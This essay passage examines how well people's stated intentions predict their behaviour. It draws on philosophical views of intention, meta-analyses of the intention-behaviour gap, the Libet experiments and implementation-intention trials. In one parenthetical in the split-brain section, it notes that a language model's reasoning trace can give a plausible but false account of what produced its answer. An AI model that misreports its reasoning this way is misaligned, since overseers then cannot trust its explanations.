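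In 3:AM's *Evidence Agency and Bad Faith*, an interview about his book on the problem, Marušić rejects the idea that we should commit only to trying. He wants to defend commitments to do difficult things, above all to resist temptation. A smoker who promises only to try has already allowed for a cigarette at Friday's party. The friend at the station is in a different position, because he can't control the traffic.

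Marušić's argument is less convincing if the smoker has already relapsed four times. Smoking was up to her each of those times too, and her health was just as good a reason to quit. If that reason makes it rational for her to believe that she will quit this time, it should have made it rational every other time, and each time she would have been wrong. To be confident now, she needs to point to something that has changed.

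She can still say sincerely that she is going to quit. The planning theory requires only that she has settled on quitting, and on Marušić's view she can also believe that she will. But if her listener doesn't know about the relapses, he may take her words as a reason to count on her. She should then tell him about them, which she can do without going back on her decision: "I'm quitting. I've failed four times, so don't rely on it yet."

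### Which evidence a listener should use

Even if Marušić is right about the smoker, her colleague can't reason as she does. Whether she smokes isn't up to him, and he can't make her quit by seeing how good it would be for her. He has to go by the evidence, including her record, how similar people have fared, and the errors psychologists have measured in people's predictions about themselves.

Her announcement is evidence too, but he should not count it twice. Suppose that, among smokers with her history, 20 per cent of those who sincerely announce that they are quitting are still not smoking a year later, compared with 5 per cent of those who make no announcement. Her announcement should then raise his estimate of her chance from 5 to 20 per cent, though he should still expect her to relapse. Her sincerity is no reason to raise it further, since the others who made announcements were sincere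 as well. For that, he would need to know something that sets her apart from them, for example that she has started a treatment she hadn't tried before.

The smoker's reasons can also help her colleague predict whether she will quit. If her daughter has developed asthma, the smoker may treat this as a reason to quit, and her colleague can treat it as evidence that she will try harder than she did last time. He should also ask about conditions she has left unsaid. She may mean that she will quit unless work gets very stressful, and he may know that her busiest month is coming.

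This may seem a cold way to treat a friend. *From Outside of Ethics*, a review of Marušić's book *Evidence and Agency* (2015), notes that people often trust others who have resolved to do difficult things. Alonso's distinction allows her colleague to rely on her in some ways without believing that she will succeed. He can put away the ashtrays before she comes to dinner, which does him no harm if she relapses. But if smoke makes him ill and he is deciding whether to share a flat with her for a year, he should remember that four out of five people in her position start smoking again.

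## How well people's stated intentions predict what they do

The three views lead to different predictions. If an intention is a desire, as Sinhababu holds, we would expect a woman to drop her plan to drive to the archive as soon as her desire to stay home became slightly stronger than her desire to go. On Bratman's theory, she would often keep the plan despite that shift. If her intention is a belief that she will go, her announcement should be about as accurate as her other beliefs about herself. Psychologists have seldom tried to decide between these views, but for decades they have asked people what they intend and then checked what they did.

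### From the questionnaire to the behaviour

In a typical study, people read a statement such as "I intend to exercise five times a week over the next month" and rate their agreement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). Some weeks later, the researchers find out what the people did. *Meta-Analysis of the Reasoned Action Approach (RAA) to Understanding Health Behaviors* (McEachan, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) collected 86 tests of this kind. The median wait was three and a half weeks, and the longest was 130 weeks.

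Some researchers measure people's intentions but not what they later do. In *Expressing intentions is not climate action*, Dablander, Lange and colleagues (2025) objected to an online study of nearly 8,000 people. The study's title described certain interventions as ones that "motivate action" on climate change, but the study measured only what participants said they intended to do.

When researchers measure both intentions and behaviour, they usually report the correlation between them, written *r*. It is 0 if people with stronger intentions are no more likely to act, and 1 if plotting behaviour against intention gives a perfect rising straight line. Squaring *r* gives the variance explained, the share of the variation in people's behaviour that a straight-line forecast from their intentions would account for.

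*The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) cites an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and behaviour, so intentions account for 28 per cent of the variance in behaviour. Sheeran calculated the correlation in 2002 from ten earlier meta-analyses covering 422 studies. *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour* (Armitage and Conner, 2001) found a correlation of 0.47, or 22 per cent of the variance, across 48 tests. It counted each group of participants once, whereas one earlier meta-analysis had counted two groups 18 times. For exercise alone, *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) found a correlation of 0.41, or 17 per cent of the variance, from 92 studies with 47,548 participants.

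Suppose the correlation between intention and behaviour in a group is 0.47, and both measures follow a bell curve. If we pick two people at random, the one with the stronger intention will also do more about 66 times in 100, compared with 50 if intention and behaviour were unrelated. Using intentions to forecast exactly how much each person will do reduces the typical error by only 12 per cent compared with guessing the average for everyone. Sheeran and Webb note that intentions still predict behaviour better than attitudes, perceived risks or personality do. How often a person has done something before predicts their behaviour about as well as their intention does.

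These correlations may be too high because many researchers rely on people's own reports of what they did. Someone who said in May that she would exercise may claim in June that she did, because she wants to look consistent. Armitage and Conner found that intention and perceived behavioural control (roughly, how easy people think the behaviour will be for them) together explained 31 per cent of the variance in self-reported behaviour, but only 20 per cent when researchers observed the behaviour or took it from records. For exercise, *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) reports a drop from 26 to 12 per cent.

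Mismatched questions can make intentions look less predictive than they are. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the cross‐section*, complain that researchers often ask whether people intend to exercise regularly over the next six months, then count their minutes of exercise in a single week. A person could exercise as much as she intended over the six months but do little in the week measured.

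In *Why Do Even Strong Intenders Sometimes Fail to Act?*, Conner and Norman (2024) measured exercise with swipe-card records from a university sports centre instead of self-reports. They asked 392 student members how far they agreed that they would exercise there at least three times a week in the next few months, then counted their visits over two weeks. Intentions and visits correlated at 0.44, so flattering self-reports can't be the whole reason that intentions predict behaviour. The 127 students who agreed most strongly averaged 2.91 visits a week, very close to what they had said. But the standard deviation was 2.64, so some of them hardly came and others came far more often than they had planned.

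### People who mean to act and don't

Sheeran divided people into four groups, according to whether they intended to act and whether they acted, because a correlation doesn't show which people fail to do what they said. In studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening, a median of 47 per cent of those who intended to act did not. Psychologists call this shortfall the intention-behaviour gap, and the people who intended to act but didn't "inclined abstainers".

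Rhodes and de Bruijn (2013) calculated a gap of 46 per cent for exercise in *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?*, and a later update covering 29,600 people found a gap of 48 per cent. People who don't intend to act are far more predictable. In the exercise studies Sheeran reviewed, 54 per cent of those who intended to exercise didn't, while only 3 per cent of those who didn't intend to exercise did so.

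Conner and Norman found the same pattern when they reanalysed a survey of almost 1,000 adults. The participants rated their intention to get the recommended amount of exercise over the next month and later reported whether they had done so:

| Answer on the intention scale | Share who got the recommended exercise |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (strongly disagree) | 0% |
| 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 4 (neutral) | 17% |
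| 5 | 28% |
| 6 | 33% |
| 7 (strongly agree) | 51% |

If someone says they won't exercise this month, a friend can be almost certain that they won't. If they say most emphatically that they will, the friend should put the chance at about half, which is still a good deal higher than his estimate should be if he hadn't heard them say so.

The size of the gap also depends on what counts as acting. In this survey, people had to reach the recommended level in all four weeks, so someone who reached it in only three counted as a failure. *From Intention to Enactment*, a study of Chinese undergraduates, counted intenders as having acted if they later described themselves as exercising regularly, and only a little over a third did not.

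People who intend to act account for most of the gap between intentions and behaviour, because they have more to do than people who don't. Someone who intends to go for a run has to remember, find the time and put his shoes on, while someone who doesn't can carry on as he is. Sheeran and Webb describe an experiment in which healthy young people had to delay an intended action by five seconds. Eight per cent forgot to do it, and 24 per cent forgot when they also had to pay attention to something else.

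Others remember but haven't made the necessary preparations. For example, people who strongly intend to use a condom often don't have one with them. Some have second thoughts when the moment comes. Many also avoid checking their progress, which Sheeran and Webb call "the ostrich problem". For instance, they don't look at their bank balance when they are trying to save. The pattern may be different for a smoker who intends to quit, since she would keep smoking if she carried on as she is.

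A survey with one questionnaire before the behaviour and one after it can't distinguish forgetting an intention from abandoning it. A woman who answers 7 when asked whether she intends to exercise, and then doesn't, may have forgotten, or she may have changed her mind the next morning.

### Why stable intentions predict better

People's intentions predict their behaviour better when those intentions are stable, which researchers check by asking about them twice before the behaviour is due. Conner and Norman report that across seven studies the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 when intentions were stable and 0.27 when they were unstable. Intentions therefore accounted for 36 per cent of the variance in behaviour in the first case and 7 per cent in the second. In another study, of healthy eating, people's intentions predicted what they ate over six years if those intentions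 had held steady for the first six months.

Conner and Norman treat stability as one sign of a strong intention. By this they mean an intention that lasts, resists attempts to change it, guides behaviour and affects how the person handles new information. Other features of an intention also help, though researchers have tested some of them very little:

- People who feel certain of their intention are easier to predict (a correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.41 for the less certain), but this comes from only two studies.
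- People whose intention comes to mind quickly when someone asks about it are also easier to predict (0.75 compared with 0.62, across five studies).
- Intentions predict exercise better when they conflict less with the person's other goals, according to six of nine tests.
- Conscientious people carry out their intentions to exercise more reliably, according to four of five tests.

Several of these factors may work by making people less likely to change their minds. In a study of exercise, intentions predicted behavior better when people were certain, expected to regret not exercising, or had exercised before, and the stability of their intentions accounted for all of this improvement. *What Predicts the Physical Activity Intention-Behavior Gap?* (Rhodes, Cox and Sayar, 2022) also lists stability, commitment and seeing oneself as someone who exercises among the factors that make intentions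 to exercise more predictive.

Intentions predict behaviour better when they come from a person's own view of the behaviour than when they come from social pressure, which fits Alonso's claim that commitment depends on the reasons an agent endorses. In some studies, poorer people carry out their intentions less often, perhaps because the same goal takes more effort with less money and time.

The result about stability is partly unsurprising, since an intention that has gone by Friday can't produce an action on Friday. It may also look stronger than it is, because people who steadily intend not to exercise count as stable and are very easy to predict. It is consistent with all three views, so it doesn't help us choose between them. In practice, the colleague who wants a lift to the archive on Friday should ask again on Thursday.

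People's intentions vary a lot from day to day. Jekauc and colleagues cite a study in which about half of the variance in people's intentions to exercise was within the same person over time, as was over three-quarters of the variance in what they did each day. They argue that a correlation across a group therefore needn't hold for any individual in it. People who intend to exercise more may exercise more than others, while a particular woman goes to the gym every Tuesday whatever she intends that week. To learn whether her intentions predict what she does, researchers would have to question her repeatedly, for example by asking every day from Monday whether she intends to go to Friday's fitness class, rather than asking only on Monday.

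Her habits would also help predict what she does. Hagger, Hamilton and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Habit and Intention on Behavior*, combined 267 studies and found that habit and intention each predicted behaviour independently. Theories of habit imply that intention should matter less for behaviour that easily becomes habitual. Hagger and colleagues found that habit mattered more for such behaviour, but did not find that intention mattered less.

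Sheeran and Webb describe research that may explain some of the conflicting results. At first, experience makes intentions better predictors, because people who have tried something are less likely to change their minds about it. After enough repetition, they do it automatically, like a man who always takes the bus, and their intentions start to predict it less well.

At the sports centre, past visits helped predict future ones even among the 127 students who had all given the strongest possible answer. Three factors together explained 41 per cent of the remaining differences in how often these students came: their past visits, how much control they felt they had, and whether they thought people important to them wanted them to exercise.

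### Whether the questionnaires measure intentions or desires

A person has an intention in Bratman's sense only if she has settled on what to do. Someone who "slightly agrees" that she intends to exercise probably hasn't settled whether to exercise. Conner and Norman mention a distinction between asking people whether they have an intention, yes or no, and asking how strong it is. The first question is closer to Bratman's idea, but most researchers use a scale that combines both questions.

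The wording of the questions also varies. Armitage and Conner sorted the studies they reviewed by whether the questions were about desires ("I want to"), intentions ("I intend to") or self-predictions ("I will", or "How likely is it that you will?"). More than half of the 154 tests mixed these types. By this scheme, the sports-centre question was a self-prediction because it began with "I will".

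When combined with perceived control, intentions explained 33 per cent of the variance in behaviour, self-predictions 29 per cent and desires 22 per cent. Perceived control also accounted for more of the explained variance when researchers had asked about desires. So people's stated intentions seem to be better evidence of what they will do than their stated desires, as Bratman would expect. But only three tests used desires and only eight used intentions, so the exact figures could easily change.

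Armitage and Conner also found that people's attitudes, the social pressure they felt and their perceived control explained 54 per cent of the variance in what they wanted to do, but only 32 per cent in what they intended to do. This fits the view that deciding involves more than being in favour of something. A defender of the desire-belief view can reply that an intention also depends on rival desires, and that the questionnaires asked about only one action. A woman may think highly of exercise and still not intend to do any because she would rather see her friends.

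The evidence is mixed on whether self-predictions are the best predictors of what people do, as the belief view might suggest. A 1988 meta-analysis by Sheppard, Hartwick and Warshaw found a correlation of 0.57 for self-predictions and 0.49 for intentions, but it counted two groups 18 times. Armitage and Conner found no such advantage once they had taken perceived control into account. This makes some sense, because people asked how likely they are to do something will already have thought about what might stop them.

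The usual questionnaire therefore measures a mixture of wanting, having decided and expecting. Some people who don't act on their stated intentions may never have had an intention in Bratman's sense. For example, people who said they strongly intended to use a condom but took no steps to have one either had an incomplete plan, which Bratman would call a failure of means-end coherence, or only liked the idea.

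A better test would be to ask people every day what they want, whether they have decided, and what they have arranged as a result. Researchers could then see whether, after a rival desire had become stronger, people who had decided were more likely to act than those who had not.

### How well people forecast their own behaviour

On the belief view, the accuracy of a stated plan depends on how well people can predict their own behaviour, and experiments have found regular errors in these predictions. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked psychology students when they would finish their honours theses. On average the students predicted 34 days but took 56, and fewer than a third finished by their predicted date. They had also estimated how long they would need if everything went as badly as possible, and even those estimates averaged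 only 49 days.

When Buehler and his colleagues asked people to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a task, most talked about how the work would go and said little about how long similar work had taken them before. People who were told to connect their past experience to their prediction no longer underestimated the time. Observers predicting when someone else would finish relied more on that person's past experience, but they tended to overestimate the time.

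In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000), Nicholas Epley and David Dunning compared people's predictions about themselves with their predictions about others. Before a charity daffodil sale at their university, 83 per cent of the students they asked said they would buy at least one. The students expected 56 per cent of their peers to do so. In the end 43 per cent did, so the students had overestimated everyone, but themselves by much more.

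People make such errors partly because they rely too heavily on how strongly they feel at the moment. In *Self-predictions overweight strength of current intentions*, Derek Koehler and Connie Poon (2006) found that the current strength of people's intentions was more closely related to their predictions than to their later behaviour. A student who feels strongly today about giving blood may be no more likely than a less enthusiastic friend to walk past the clinic on the right day. Sheeran and Webb also describe people who set goals while calm or well fed and fail to allow for how they will feel when hungry or aroused. Sinhababu's Susie makes a similar mistake when she plans to leave Robert.

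An optimistic plan can help the person who makes it even if it is a poor forecast. Sheeran and Webb cite research by Zhang and Fishbach in which people put more effort into optimistic goals than into realistic ones and performed better as a result. This partly supports Velleman's idea that expecting to do something can help bring it about. But someone who needs a student's thesis by a certain date should still ask how long the student's last long essay took.

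### What asking and announcing do to behaviour

Asking people what they intend to do may change what they do. Before the 1984 American presidential election, Anthony Greenwald and his colleagues telephoned a small number of students and asked some of them whether they expected to vote. They reported in 1987 that 87 per cent of the students they asked went on to vote, compared with 62 per cent of those they didn't ask. In 2003, Jennifer Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich reported that the question did not increase turnout in a replication with a larger sample.

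Later reviews suggest a much smaller effect than Greenwald's. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Chantelle Wood and colleagues, 2016) combined 116 published tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations, with larger effects for behaviour that is easy and socially desirable. With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen person who was asked would do more of the behaviour than one who wasn't about 57 times in 100. Angela Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) reviewed randomised trials on health and found an effect of only 0.09, along with signs that researchers had published successful trials more often than unsuccessful ones.

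Conner and Norman describe studies in which asking people whether they would regret not acting made their intentions better predictors of whether they visited a sports centre or attended cervical screening. In the screening study, this worked only if the question about regret came before the question about intention, so people seem to have considered the possible regret when deciding. Researchers can't be sure that measuring intentions leaves them unchanged, but an effect of 0.09 or even 0.24 is too small to account for correlations of 0.4 or 0.5 between intention and behaviour.

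Telling other people about a plan may in some cases make a person less likely to carry it out, though it is commonly expected to help. Sheeran and Webb cite experiments by Peter Gollwitzer and his colleagues (2009) on intentions that serve a person's identity, such as a law student's intention to study hard in order to become a lawyer. In one experiment, committed law students wrote down such an intention and then had time to work on legal cases. Those whose intention the experimenter had read and acknowledged spent less time working than those who thought nobody had seen it. Gollwitzer's explanation is that once other people notice the intention, the student already feels something like a lawyer and has less need to act.

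These experiments were small, and they don't show that people should keep all their plans to themselves. In a 2016 meta-analysis of studies in which people tracked their progress towards a goal, Benjamin Harkin and colleagues found that tracking helped more when people reported their results or made them public. Telling others how many pages one has written gives them something to check, unlike telling them that one is going to write a book. If the woman mentions that she plans to drive to the archive on Friday, she is unlikely to feel that this has made her a historian, and a colleague who is counting on a lift will notice if she doesn't come.

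## Whether people's plans cause their actions or only accompany them

People who say they will exercise do so far more often than people who say they won't, even though about half of those who say they will don't. But plans could predict actions without causing them. For example, a habit or mood might lead a woman both to say on Monday that she will drive to the archive and to drive there on Friday.

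Some psychologists and neuroscientists argue that a person cannot observe what produces her actions. Instead, she infers her intention from what she is doing and thinking and from what she knows about why people usually do such things. She does this so quickly that it feels like looking inward. On this view, the plan she reports is an interpretation of causes hidden from her, and it may be wrong even when she is honest.

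### Reporting causes that one cannot observe

Much of the evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No one mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the researchers suggested it might have.

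In another study, students memorised pairs of words. Those whose list included "ocean" and "moon" were about twice as likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. They gave reasons such as that their mother used Tide. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who had only heard an experiment described often gave the same explanations as those who had taken part. They inferred that the participants were relying on common ideas about why people do things, as the outsiders had to.

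Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described a more striking case in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of a patient's brain to treat his epilepsy. The researchers showed a chicken's claw to the left half, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. He then pointed to related pictures, choosing a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The half of his brain that could speak had not seen the snow, but he explained at once that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. (A language model's reasoning trace can also give a plausible but false account of what produced its answer.)

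These people were wrong about why they had acted, but they could still have correctly predicted what they would do. A shopper who said "I'll take the pair on the right" would have been an excellent guide to which pair she took. Similarly, the woman's plan might control her drive to the archive even if she is wrong about why she made it. Ben Newell and David Shanks also objected in 2014 that shoppers in the stocking study may have looked at the pairs from left to right and tended to favour the latest one unless an earlier one seemed better. If so, the order in which they compared the pairs affected their choice, and they were right to deny that position as such had made a difference.

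### The urge to move and the readiness potential

In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act in Relation to Onset of Cerebral Activity* (1983), Benjamin Libet and his colleagues tried to time the start of an action. They asked people to flex a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it while watching a dot circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds. Afterwards, the participants reported where the dot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded a slow build-up of electrical activity called the readiness potential. It is too faint to measure reliably before a single movement, so the researchers averaged the recordings from about forty movements.

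When participants in Libet's experiments had not planned when to move, brain activity began building up about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but they reported feeling the urge only about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet concluded that the brain begins a voluntary action before the person is aware of wanting to act. He thought a person could still veto the movement, in a window of roughly 100 milliseconds. In a 2008 brain-scanning study, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues could predict which of two buttons people would press from activity several seconds earlier, but they were right only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

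Mele argues in *Effective Intentions* (2009) that such findings don't support the sceptics' conclusions. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks the early brain activity is more likely to be an urge, or preparation for one, than a decision. He cites reaction-time studies, in which people who are ready to move at a signal take only about a quarter of a second to do so. If the activity 550 milliseconds before the movement were a decision to move now, it would be strange for it to take more than twice as long to produce the same movement.

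*An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement* (2012), by Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene, offers another explanation of the build-up. In their model, activity *x* in the brain's movement system changes from moment to moment as follows:

```
change in x  =  (I − k·x)·Δt  +  random noise
```

Here *I* is a weak, constant push towards moving, which comes from having agreed to move at some point. The term *k·x* is a leak that brings the activity back down, and Δ*t* is a short time interval. The push alone is too weak to bring *x* to the threshold for a movement, so the person moves only when noise carries *x* over it.

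Libet's method lines up the recordings at the moment of movement and averages backwards. Since *x* must have risen to reach the threshold, the average shows a smooth climb beforehand, even if nothing had been decided when the climb began. Averaging a river's level over the days before each flood would likewise show a steady rise, though on many of those days the river might still have gone down again. On this model, people commit to moving when *x* crosses the threshold, which is much closer to when they report the urge.

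Schurger and his colleagues tested the model by sometimes interrupting the waiting participants with a click that told them to move at once. The model implies that people will respond fastest when the noise has already brought them near the threshold. As expected, a slow build-up preceded the fastest responses. This removes the main reason for thinking that the brain had already decided half a second before the movement. It doesn't prove that a conscious decision causes the movement, since the threshold crossing might be unconscious.

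There is also reason to doubt that findings about wrist movements apply to plans in general. In a 2019 study by Uri Maoz and colleagues, people chose between two charities. In some trials, the choice affected which charity would receive a large donation, while in others both would receive the same amount either way. The usual readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but was largely absent before the ones that mattered.

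Libet's participants had also agreed at the start of the session to flex their wrists from time to time. That plan explains why they spent an hour flexing their wrists rather than tapping their feet. The experiment measured how they picked a moment to carry out a plan they already had.

### Feeling that one caused an action

Daniel Wegner extended the sceptical argument in *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002). He held that we feel we have willed an action when a thought about it comes just before it, fits it and seems to be its only cause. In his view that feeling is only an inference, and unconscious processes might produce both the thought and the action without the thought causing the action.

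In an experiment Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley published in 1999, two people rested their hands on a small board attached to a computer mouse and together moved a cursor over pictures of objects. About every thirty seconds they stopped and rated how much they had intended the stop. One of them secretly worked for the experimenters, who sometimes told her to bring the cursor to a particular picture, such as a swan. The real participant heard the word "swan" through headphones before or just after the stop. Participants felt that they had intended the stop more when they heard the word one or five seconds before it than when they heard it thirty seconds before or one second after.

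The experiment shows that people can feel that they intended something another person brought about. This doesn't show that the feeling is usually wrong, just as optical illusions don't show that we never see what is in front of us. Wegner also described an intention as a conscious thought about an action that comes immediately before the action. Mele objects that a driver who sees that he is about to hit another car has such a thought without intending to hit it. Someone can also form an intention weeks in advance and not think about it when the time comes.

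Other psychologists have claimed that people can pursue goals without knowing what triggered those goals. In *Introduction*, an overview of research on intentional action, Seebaß, Schmitz and Gollwitzer describe a woman who arrives at a party with no plan to make friends. The music and clothes activate a goal she has often had at parties, so she keeps returning to conversations, though she couldn't say she was trying to meet people. They also cite John Bargh's finding that people who had just read words associated with old age walked away more slowly. When Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated this study in 2012 with automatic timing, they found no such effect. In a second experiment, it appeared only when the experimenters expected participants to walk slowly. Such findings therefore support the sceptic less than they once seemed to.

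### Changing intentions to see whether behaviour follows

To find out whether intentions cause behaviour, researchers have to change people's intentions and see whether their behaviour changes too. Webb and Sheeran's *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) covers 47 experiments in which a treatment significantly strengthened people's intentions relative to a randomly assigned control group. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. This means a randomly chosen treated person would have a stronger intention than a randomly chosen untreated person about 68% of the time, and would do more of the behaviour about 60% of the time.

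*Implementation intentions* (Prestwich, Sheeran and colleagues, 2015) concludes from this that intentions control behaviour less than the correlations had suggested. But the drop from 0.66 for intentions to 0.36 for behaviour is about what those correlations predict. If Sheeran's average correlation of 0.53 came entirely from the effect of intentions on behaviour, raising intentions by 0.66 would raise behaviour by 0.66 × 0.53, or 0.35.

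The treatments also changed more than intentions, which is a better reason for caution. A leaflet that persuades someone to exercise may also make her more confident or tell her where the nearest pool is. Conner and Norman (2025) report in *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* that Webb and Sheeran found 15 more experiments in which intentions hardly changed (0.07), but behaviour still rose by 0.20. If we subtract this from 0.36, the larger change in intentions accounts for only 0.16. This estimate is rough because the two sets of experiments used different treatments, but it suggests that much of the effect on behaviour had other causes. Statistical tests also indicated that changes in intentions explained only part of the effect.

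Experiments that changed intentions more tended to change behaviour more, with a correlation of 0.57 between the two effects. Later reviews found the same general pattern, though the effects on behaviour varied. In 11 experiments on exercise, intentions rose by 0.45 and behaviour by only 0.15. In 25 experiments on exercise or healthy eating, intentions rose by 0.64 and behaviour by 0.41.

Webb and Sheeran also found that changing people's intentions had more effect on their behaviour when they had more control over it, and when the researchers followed them for less than about twelve weeks. The effect was smaller in circumstances that encourage habits. These findings fit the idea that an intention produces action if it lasts and nothing gets in the way, though an influence that fades with time would produce a similar pattern.

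### Plans of the form "if this happens, I will do that"

Other experiments change how people plan to reach their goals, but not the goals themselves. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer distinguished a goal intention, such as "I intend to exercise", from an implementation intention, which specifies what the person will do and in what situation, such as "If it is seven in the morning and I have finished my coffee, I will go jogging for twenty minutes."

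*Implementation Intentions and Effective Goal Pursuit* (Gollwitzer and Brandstatter, 1997) found that people completed difficult projects about three times as often when they had planned when and where to act. But these people had chosen to plan, so they may have cared more about their projects. In the next study, the researchers therefore asked all participants to write a report, within two days of Christmas Eve, on how they had spent it. They told half of the participants to decide when and where they would write it. About three-quarters of this group finished on time, compared with a third of the others.

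Prestwich and colleagues describe an experiment by Henk Aarts and his colleagues in which all the participants were to collect a coupon from a nearby room later on. Half of them planned how to collect it, and the other half planned how to spend it. They then did a seemingly unrelated task, deciding as quickly as possible whether strings of letters were words. Those who had planned how to collect the coupon recognised words such as "corridor" faster, and 80 per cent of them collected it, compared with 50 per cent of the others. The quicker recognition statistically explained the difference in collection rates, so the plan seems to have worked partly by making people readier to notice the place where they had to act.

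Gollwitzer thinks that these plans also let the situation trigger the action, so that a person who meets the cue responds quickly and without deciding again. Seebaß and colleagues cite evidence that this can happen even when the cue appears too briefly for her to see it consciously.

The wording of a plan can also matter. In a study of children aged five to eight, those who told themselves "If a distraction comes up, then I will ignore it" coped better with attractive distractions than those who told themselves "I will ignore distractions!" Both groups had the same aim, so the difference presumably came from linking the response to a cue.

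In 2006, Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. The tests had over 8,000 participants in total, according to Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011). Sheeran and his colleagues have since analysed 642 tests and found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. Plans worked better if they had an "if-then" form, if people were strongly motivated to reach their goal, and if they rehearsed the plan.

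Motivation matters because an implementation intention normally serves a goal. Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer (2005) found that planning when and where to study helped only students who strongly intended to study. Similarly, if a man plans to jog after his coffee but loses interest in jogging, finishing the coffee won't make him go.

### Planning prompts outside the laboratory

Large field trials have usually found much smaller effects than these. Before a 2008 American primary election, David Nickerson and Todd Rogers had callers ask people when they would vote, where they would come from and what they would do beforehand. The calls raised turnout by 4.1 percentage points among the people reached. Katherine Milkman and colleagues reported in 2011 that vaccination rates rose from about 33 to 37 per cent when a company's letter about flu shots prompted employees to write down a date and time.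 That is a useful gain from a small change to a letter, but it is about 0.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.65 in the 2006 meta-analysis.

Other trials have found little or no lasting benefit from planning. In *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions* (2018), Mariana Carrera and colleagues studied 877 members of a private gym. Half planned the days and times of their gym visits for the next two weeks, and the other half recorded when they had exercised over the previous two. Those who made plans came no more often, although most members thought that planning helped. The trial was large enough to rule out all but a small benefit. In a 2020 study, René Kizilcec and colleagues tested planning exercises and other techniques with about a quarter of a million students on 247 online courses. The planning exercises increased students' activity in the first few weeks but did not make them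 more likely to complete their courses.

One possible explanation is that many people already have plans. Nickerson and Rogers found a much larger effect among people who were the only eligible voter in their household, perhaps because people who live together had already talked about when they would vote. Gym members may already have a routine. *Self-regulatory Problems* points out that a plan also adds little when people face few barriers, since a strong goal and some confidence may be enough.

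The prompts also leave out much of what made plans effective in the laboratory. Few people rehearse a plan after reading a letter, and some never read the letter. A time such as "Tuesday at six" is a weaker cue than a door the person is about to walk past. A gym member also has to get herself there again and again, whereas someone getting a vaccination has to remember and act only once.

Publication bias probably accounts for part of the difference. With 30 people in each group, the groups have to differ by about half a standard deviation for the result to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations and journals prefer significant results, the small trials they publish will mostly be those that overestimated it. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared published trials of "nudges" (simple changes in how people are informed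 or offered choices) with all the trials run by two organisations that advise American governments. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who acted by 8.7 percentage points in the published trials and by 1.4 in the complete set. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70 per cent of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples. They studied many kinds of nudges, so the figure may be different for planning prompts.

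These trials are good evidence that plans can affect what people do, though the typical effect outside the laboratory may be small. Even the four-point rise in vaccinations counts against the claim that plans never make a difference, because the employer assigned the letters at random.

### Mele's argument against the sceptic

Mele uses experiments on implementation intentions to argue that conscious intentions do cause actions. He describes two of them in a passage from his book *Free* (2014), which the blog post *Free Intentions* reproduces. In one, researchers asked some of a group of women who wanted to examine their breasts for signs of cancer during the next month to write down when and where they would do it. All of these women did the examination, compared with 53 per cent of the others, and all but one did it at roughly the time and place they had written down. In the other, recovering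 drug addicts had to write a résumé by the end of the day. Eighty per cent of those who decided in the morning when and where they would write it did so, compared with none of those who decided when and where they would eat lunch.

His argument is roughly this:

1. The people who planned were conscious of their plans, since they had just written them down or decided on them.
2. People assigned to make a relevant plan acted much more often than people with the same goal who made no such plan.
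3. The best explanation is that their conscious intentions, or the brain states underlying them, helped to produce the actions.
4. So it is false that conscious intentions never help to produce actions.

The sceptic can accept the first two steps and reject the third. The experimenters changed whether people went through planning, which includes hearing the instruction, picturing the place, writing a note and handing it to someone who may later ask about it. Any of these could leave a link in memory that later triggers the action, with the conscious intention as a by-product. To show that consciousness made the difference, researchers would have to give two groups the same plan and make only one group aware of it, and it is hard to see how they could.

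Mele's own defence against Wegner makes this reply harder to dismiss. He suggests that people may have intentions they aren't conscious of, which would explain how an intention could produce an action before the person was aware of the intention. But if such intentions exist, the women might have formed one while writing their notes, and it alone might have caused what they did later.

Mele could answer that nobody has shown that people can make detailed plans for next week unconsciously, so conscious planning is the only known way to get the effect. The dispute is then whether consciousness itself contributes something or merely accompanies the kind of planning that works. The colleague who wants a lift to the archive doesn't need to settle this. If the woman's planning on Monday leaves her in a state that gets her to the archive on Friday, he has good reason to care about her plan, whether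 or not she is conscious of that state when she starts the car.

The two sets of findings also cover different times, since Libet studied the last half-second before a movement and Mele's examples concern plans people made hours or weeks ahead. The urge Libet's participants reported could have come too late to affect their wrists, even though conscious planning causes much of what people do. The research on cues suggests something like this, since a planned response seems to need conscious thought when the person makes the plan but little or none when she carries it out.

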